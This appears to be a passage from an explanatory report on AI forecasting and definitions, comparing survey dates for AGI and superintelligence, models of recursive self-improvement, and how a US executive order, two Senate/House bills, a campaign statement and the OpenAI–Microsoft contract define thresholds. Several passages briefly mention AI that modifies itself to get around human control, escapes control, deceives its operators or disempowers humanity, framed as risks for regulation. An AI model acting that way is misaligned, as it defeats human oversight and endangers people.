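The same survey gave a date of 2098 for the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the 56-year gap, since both questions are about what machines could do. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the differences in wording contribute. Perhaps people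 imagine separate exercises when they read "task" and a real nurse or judge when they read "occupation".

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The answers also predate GPT-5.

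### What counts as arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts and superforecasters about a more specific threshold. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, from a survey in April and May 2026.

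Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The overall chance that experts give AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two questions. The institute also asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a system first qualifies.

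The panel may be too cautious. Its median forecast for the longest METR time horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But the time horizon measures performance on software tasks, which is only weakly related to whether AI can outperform top professionals in every office job.

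Metaculus has two questions that depend on fixed tests. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well on questions about ambiguous sentences, US college-entrance mathematics and an old video game. The "first general" AI must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes text, images and audio, pass harder knowledge and programming tests, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system that can't control a robot would fail the last of these.

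*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gave mid-2030 as the February 2025 forecast for the "first general" AI. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032, about two years later, even though AI had improved quickly in between. It showed August 2028 for the weaker threshold. One possible reason for the later date is that forecasters now expect the robotics test to take longer than the others.

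Forecasts also differ for reasons other than wording. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its previous survey expected AI to be better than humans at every cognitive task by 2030. This threshold covers more tasks than the Forecasting Research Institute's question, yet the forecast date is twenty years earlier. People who choose to take such a survey may already expect rapid progress.

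In October 2026, the news outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI systems that perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, about 22% thought such AI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years.

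| Question | What the AI must do | Comparison | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Every task, better and more cheaply | Human workers | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Human workers | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical job | Professional at the 90th percentile | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
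| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four tests on a computer | Human judges and fixed scores | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general" | Turing test, knowledge, programming and robotics | Human judges and fixed scores | October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, earlier survey | Every cognitive task, better | "Humans" | 2030 |
| Cybernews, AGI | A wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-trained person | 2029–2031 |

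### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts a chain of milestones, each of which should help developers reach the next. The first is the Automated Coder, which the leading AI company has reached if it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which could automate the rest of AI research. The third is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which is much better than the best individuals.

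AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, called this roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that progress would probably be slower. In December 2025, a new model predicted that AI would fully automate coding three to five years later than the previous model had predicted. In a later scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, but the group writes that it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

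By November 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its forecast dates earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's newest update, whose title begins "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this update followed a report by METR. Unlike the AI Futures Project, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development.

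Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project counts these as milestones before superintelligence. Readers who compare only the dates could therefore think the two forecasts agree when they refer to different systems.

Dates that move by several years and then move back within two years are weak evidence for any particular year. The order of the milestones is more informative, because it makes the forecast depend on whether automating coding and research greatly speeds up AI development, which researchers can check.

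### How long between the two?

AI Impacts has asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. In 2022, the median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 60% chance within thirty. This period starts only once machines outperform people at every task. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and an AI that can do any task at least as well as the best humans in that field. Its period starts much earlier, so the two periods could differ greatly in length even for the same future.

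In the Cybernews survey, 5.9% of researchers thought that superintelligence, defined as AI considerably better than the best experts across many fields, already existed. About 21% expected it in six to ten years, and 13% thought it might take over 25 years. Just over half said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% said superintelligence would, according to the French outlet Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. So at least some of them think a breakthrough is needed for superintelligence but not for AGI.

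It is tempting to take the median date for each threshold and subtract one from the other, but this can be badly wrong. Here are three invented forecasters:

| Forecaster | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| Second | 2030 | 2060 | 30 years |
| Third | 2050 | 2051 | 1 year |
| Median | 2030 | 2051 | 1 year |

Subtracting the median date for human-level AI from the median date for superintelligence gives 21 years, although two of the three forecasters expect an interval of one year. Researchers have to ask about the interval directly to learn what people think about it.

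### Why the interval might be short

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that progress will speed up greatly once AI does as much thinking as people do. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Suppose human research effort starts at 100 units and grows by 4% a year, while AI's starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold each year. The total rises from 101 to 114 after one year, 208 after two and about 1,112 after three, by which time AI contributes about 90% of it.

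Genewein and colleagues also estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, which multiply to about 11. At that rate, a company that could run a thousand human-level systems could run a million of them three years later, even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. This assumes that investors keep spending 2.5 times as much each year as the year before.

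More research effort does not guarantee equally large gains in ability, because the easiest improvements usually come first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adapt a standard model of economic growth to this problem. They define algorithmic efficiency, *A*, so that it doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. If the yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to *A*ᵉ, then its percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*e*−1). Starting from growth of 40% a year, with a fixed number of people and computers, the exponent makes a large difference:

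| Exponent *e* | Growth at the start | After *A* doubles | After *A* doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 57% | 80% |

Progress accelerates by itself only if *e* is greater than 1, which means that each gain in ability raises research output faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the model, *e* is the sum of two effects. The first is how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find. The second is the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI and more capable AI finds better algorithms. If the first effect is 0.4, for example, the loop must contribute more than 0.6.

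Cunningham and colleagues show that even with fully automated research, progress would slow down if *e* were below 1. A machine able to design better machines would therefore not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although Good assumed it "unquestionably" would.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which one extra point takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so steady progress has required both to grow at the same rate. For acceleration to sustain itself, one extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%.

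They compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

The conclusion is very sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving. If efficiency grew faster with the same research effort, ideas must be easier to find, so the loop does not need to be as strong. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold growth a year but also list higher ones. Keeping their other assumptions gives these thresholds:

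| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain required per index point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the 9% estimate would be above the threshold. But 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. People also account for only part of research effort, since experiments need computing power too. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point, below all three thresholds.

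An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues say the effect is probably rising, so their estimate is decent evidence about 2025 and early 2026 but much weaker for 2027. In a note for METR (2026), two of them write that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

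Two findings support forecasts of faster progress. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, but the comparison concerns judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength for longer.

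OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that the company values the work, but it also means that research effort is growing faster, so each improvement may be taking more effort. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can accelerate even then, if effort grows quickly enough. The recent acceleration in Anthropic's internal index, which METR studied, could therefore come from AI improving itself, more chips and staff, or both.

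Forecasters also disagree about how strong the loop will become. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to autonomously build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast could come true without effective compute growing three times as fast, since an automated process can still be slow.

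### Where an acceleration might stop

An acceleration can be temporary. If training a model has two 50-day stages and AI makes one of them almost instant, training still takes about 50 days, so it is only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a "growth spurt". Shortages of chips, data or human research judgement could also end an acceleration. Opposition could too. Local protests stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

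If *e* stayed above 1, the formula would give infinite efficiency after a finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to bend the curve into an S shape long before that, but nobody knows at what level it would flatten. The best groups of people could stay ahead of AI for decades if that level is just above human, while the interval between the two thresholds could be very short if it is much higher.

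Cunningham and colleagues also consider an acceleration limited to "narrow" abilities that computers can easily test, such as improving algorithms. AI might then become far better than any research group at mathematics and software while improving slowly at diplomacy or housing policy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could meet the AI Futures Project's early milestones, and perhaps lead forecasters to announce an intelligence explosion, without producing a system that outperforms people at virtually everything.

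### A question about groups

None of the questions above compares AI with a human group. AI Impacts compares AI with human workers, the Forecasting Research Institute with a strong professional, and the AI Futures Project and Cybernews with top individuals. The interval in Metaculus's question also ends at a threshold set by the best humans in each field. The Forecasting Research Institute does use a group, its own panel, but only to decide whether AGI has arrived. Even perfect forecasts on all these questions would therefore not show when AI will be able to outperform an organization, for example by designing a better aircraft than Boeing can.

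A better forecasting question would define the contest before asking when an AI system will win it. For example, forecasters could estimate when an AI system working without human help will first beat teams of up to 200 engineers on 29 design projects in a row. An independent body would choose the projects and set the rules in advance, including the required margin, such as 10% lower running costs with no loss of safety.

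The same body could measure the interval by running a second contest, with the same projects and rules, in which the AI faces one experienced engineer at a time. Forecasters would then estimate how many months separate the AI's first success against individuals from its first success against teams. The projects would have to be small enough for one person to attempt, so the comparison would understate the advantage teams have on very large projects.

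Someone would have to promise the money for the test in advance. Otherwise, a forecast of 2040 might mean that AI will be too weak until then, or only that nobody will pay for the test sooner. Forecasters should also give separate dates for a world in which governments or companies deliberately slow development, because that delay would be little evidence of how hard the second threshold is to reach.

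## How do laws, contracts and campaigns define the thresholds?

In law and politics, "superintelligence" can mean anything from a spam filter to a machine that outperforms every human. A 2026 US executive order applies the term to all AI, two bills in Congress set the threshold at or near human level, and a public campaign sets it much higher. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once defined AGI by how much profit it could earn. None of these definitions clearly requires a machine to outperform the best groups of people, and most don't specify how to test whether a machine meets the threshold.

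### Renaming AI by executive order

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the older term. Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, describes the change as an attempt to improve the technology's public image and mentions a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

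The order changes the name but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises this as a machine-based system that can pursue goals set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition doesn't set a standard of performance or compare the system with anyone, so every current language model is a "Super Intelligence" under federal law. A heating controller that learns when a tenant gets home and decides when to warm her flat would probably qualify too, even if it was usually wrong.

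The law firm Arnold & Porter writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. But it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities of today's systems. The order does not require him to publish the proposal, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December.

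Only Congress could adopt the new definition, and the change would affect other laws that rely on the old one. If Congress limited the term to systems with exceptional abilities and used it throughout those laws, a simple program that scores job applicants might no longer fall under rules that now cover it. A broad definition would keep such programs covered, but the word "super" would then not indicate how capable a system is.

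The new name could also spread beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump's claim that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, will soon make the term mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal process with a cost-benefit analysis, and opponents could challenge it in court for forcing companies to use certain words. If the rule survived, companies might have to use the term when describing their products to investors, even for products as simple as spam filters.

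California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a contrary order on 30 September. The text quoted in Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged* tells state agencies to keep using the old name unless that conflicts with the law. The quoted text contains no definition or threshold, although the governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), presents the order as one to "actually define" artificial intelligence. Federal and state offices in California would therefore use different names, SI and AI, for the same chatbot.

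### Two bills in Congress

Exactly a year before Trump's order, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that does define the term. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them. The system must be able to work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

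Most researchers would call this human-level AI, because matching people is enough. OpenAI's charter is stricter on this point and requires even AGI to outperform humans.

A current model might meet the definition, depending on which humans the senators had in mind. The best models very probably match individual professionals on self-contained digital tasks, and a typical adult would be easier to match. The self-modification condition is lenient, because the words "potentially" and "plausibly" mean that no demonstration is needed. Working autonomously for long periods would be the hardest condition to meet, since OpenAI's agents completed only an estimated 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

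But the bill's duties do not depend on the definition, so a developer would have little reason to argue about it. The duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). They would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code or model parameters on request. Refusing would cost at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary would study whether systems could reach superintelligence and give Congress options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. In February 2026, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the bill as proposed.

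The definition matters far more in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which would permanently ban superintelligence. According to their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that could easily be modified to do so.

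News reports describe a higher threshold. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the system must exceed human cognitive ability. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the definition as AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. The difference could decide whether someone goes to prison, because a system that only equalled professional translators, accountants and lawyers might be illegal under "match or exceed" but would not be under "surpasses".

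A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition does not require broad ability, so it might cover a system that was good only at designing deadly viruses. Nobody could test this capability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from safer tests, such as whether the system can find mistakes in a laboratory procedure.

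A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would make these decisions. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect powerful models before release and order dangerous systems to be disconnected from the internet or disabled. People who recklessly broke certain rules could face up to 20 years in prison.

TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities become unacceptable. That is a serious weakness in a criminal law, because US courts can strike down a law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Sanders and Casar have a good reason to set the threshold low. If a machine could escape human control, it would be too late to wait for proof that it outperformed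 everyone. But the wording in their summary is so broad that it might ban models that millions of people already use.

Before anyone settled that question, developers would have to stop work on their most advanced systems. The House version of the bill covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Until the department had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not yet public. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that amount to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the pause would affect practically every leading developer.

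A limit on computing power is easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, but it goes out of date. Suppose better algorithms mean that developers need only a third as much computing each year to train an equally capable model, roughly the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, so both later models would fall below Hawley and Blumenthal's limit. The Energy Secretary could propose a new limit, but Congress would have to approve it, whereas Sanders and Casar would have the new department adjust their limit every year.

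Neither the House nor the Senate version of the proposed ban has left committee, and Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Superintelligence Statement in October 2025. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement, as quoted in a draft bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, along with "strong public buy-in".

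The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's definition and much more demanding than the definition in either bill. "All humans" most naturally means every individual, though it could also mean humanity working together. No published result suggests that a current model meets even the first reading, which is easier to meet.

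The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a system had reached this level, or whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe and 30% thought it might kill everyone, people would disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. A ban on development must also take effect before superintelligence exists, so a government would have to predict which training run might produce it.

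A campaign can leave these details to lawmakers, and broad wording makes it easier for people who disagree about them to sign. The details can still change what a ban covers. Sanders and Casar also want to prohibit superintelligence, but their summary sets the threshold at matching humans on a broad range of tasks, rather than significantly outperforming them on essentially all tasks.

### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

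Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and the companies' original agreement excluded AGI from the technology that Microsoft could use commercially. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. These terms gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

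Profit is a poor substitute for intelligence, though it is easier to measure. A chatbot that made a profit of $50 a year from each of 200 million subscribers would earn $100 billion in ten years, even if it never matched a professional at anything. A machine that outperformed every research institute would fail the test if its owner gave the results away. The reported wording also refers to what systems *could* earn, so the companies might have had to agree on a profit forecast before agreeing that AGI existed.

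OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Until then, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. A panel is a sensible safeguard when one side gains from a declaration, but the companies did not publish the definition of AGI the panel would use.

New terms announced in April 2026 appear to have made the panel largely irrelevant. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so when its president announced the "AGI era" five months later, the announcement probably did not change what the company owed.

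Most of these texts leave several of the five choices open:

| Text | Tasks | People | Time and tools | Margin and reliability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 2026 | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | None | Open | None | Any task |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Cognitive tasks, with autonomy and possible self-modification | "Human" | "Long stretches of time", otherwise open | Parity; reliability open | Most |
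| Sanders and Casar's summary, 2026 | Cognitive tasks, or disempowering humanity | "Human" | Open | Parity; reliability open | "A broad range" |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Open | Significant lead; reliability open | Essentially all |
| OpenAI and Microsoft's reported test, 2023 | Anything profitable | None | Open | About $100 billion in profit | Open |

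### Should laws track general ability or specific dangers?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that policy should track particular dangerous abilities, such as helping make biological weapons or attacking computer systems. Hendrycks also led the work on the ten-domain AGI Score, so he does not think general ability is impossible to measure.

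Current systems are much better at some tasks than others, which supports this argument. A model might be able to design a dangerous virus while failing at most office jobs, so a law that applied only to human-level AI would take effect too late. Such a model might also be small enough to fall below a limit on computing power. Another model could match people at almost everything but have no ability that threatens anyone's life.

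Specific dangers are also easier to test for and guard against. One of the laws Newsom signed on the same day as his order requires gene synthesis companies, which make custom DNA, to verify their customers and check what they ship. This makes it harder to turn a virus design into a real virus, whether the design came from an AI system or a person.

Another California law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, counts a risk from an advanced model as "catastrophic" only if it involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Applying this definition requires estimating how likely the harm is, but not deciding whether the model is as intelligent as a person.

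The main objection to such laws is that a list covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. A list from a few years ago might have left out persuasion in writing, where AI now outperforms champion debaters. Abilities that would not look alarming on their own can also be dangerous in combination. For example, a system that can write convincing letters, open bank accounts and hire people could commit fraud on a huge scale. The objection is strongest for superintelligence, because a machine better than people at nearly everything would probably find ways to cause harm that nobody had listed.

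Making the list longer helps, but it also makes harmless models more likely to be flagged. Suppose regulators test for 20 dangerous abilities, and each test wrongly flags 2% of harmless models. If these errors are independent, about a third of harmless models will fail at least one test.

The two approaches work better together. A general threshold, such as a limit on computing power, is a reasonable way to choose which models to inspect, because a developer inspected by mistake loses only some time and money. A ban or a prison sentence needs stronger grounds, such as a demonstrated ability to cause a particular kind of harm. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes closest to this arrangement. Under the bill, developers must take part if their systems use enough computing power, and those systems are then tested for dangers such as deceiving their operators or helping foreign adversaries build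 weapons. Examiners who found something unexpected could add it to the next round of tests.
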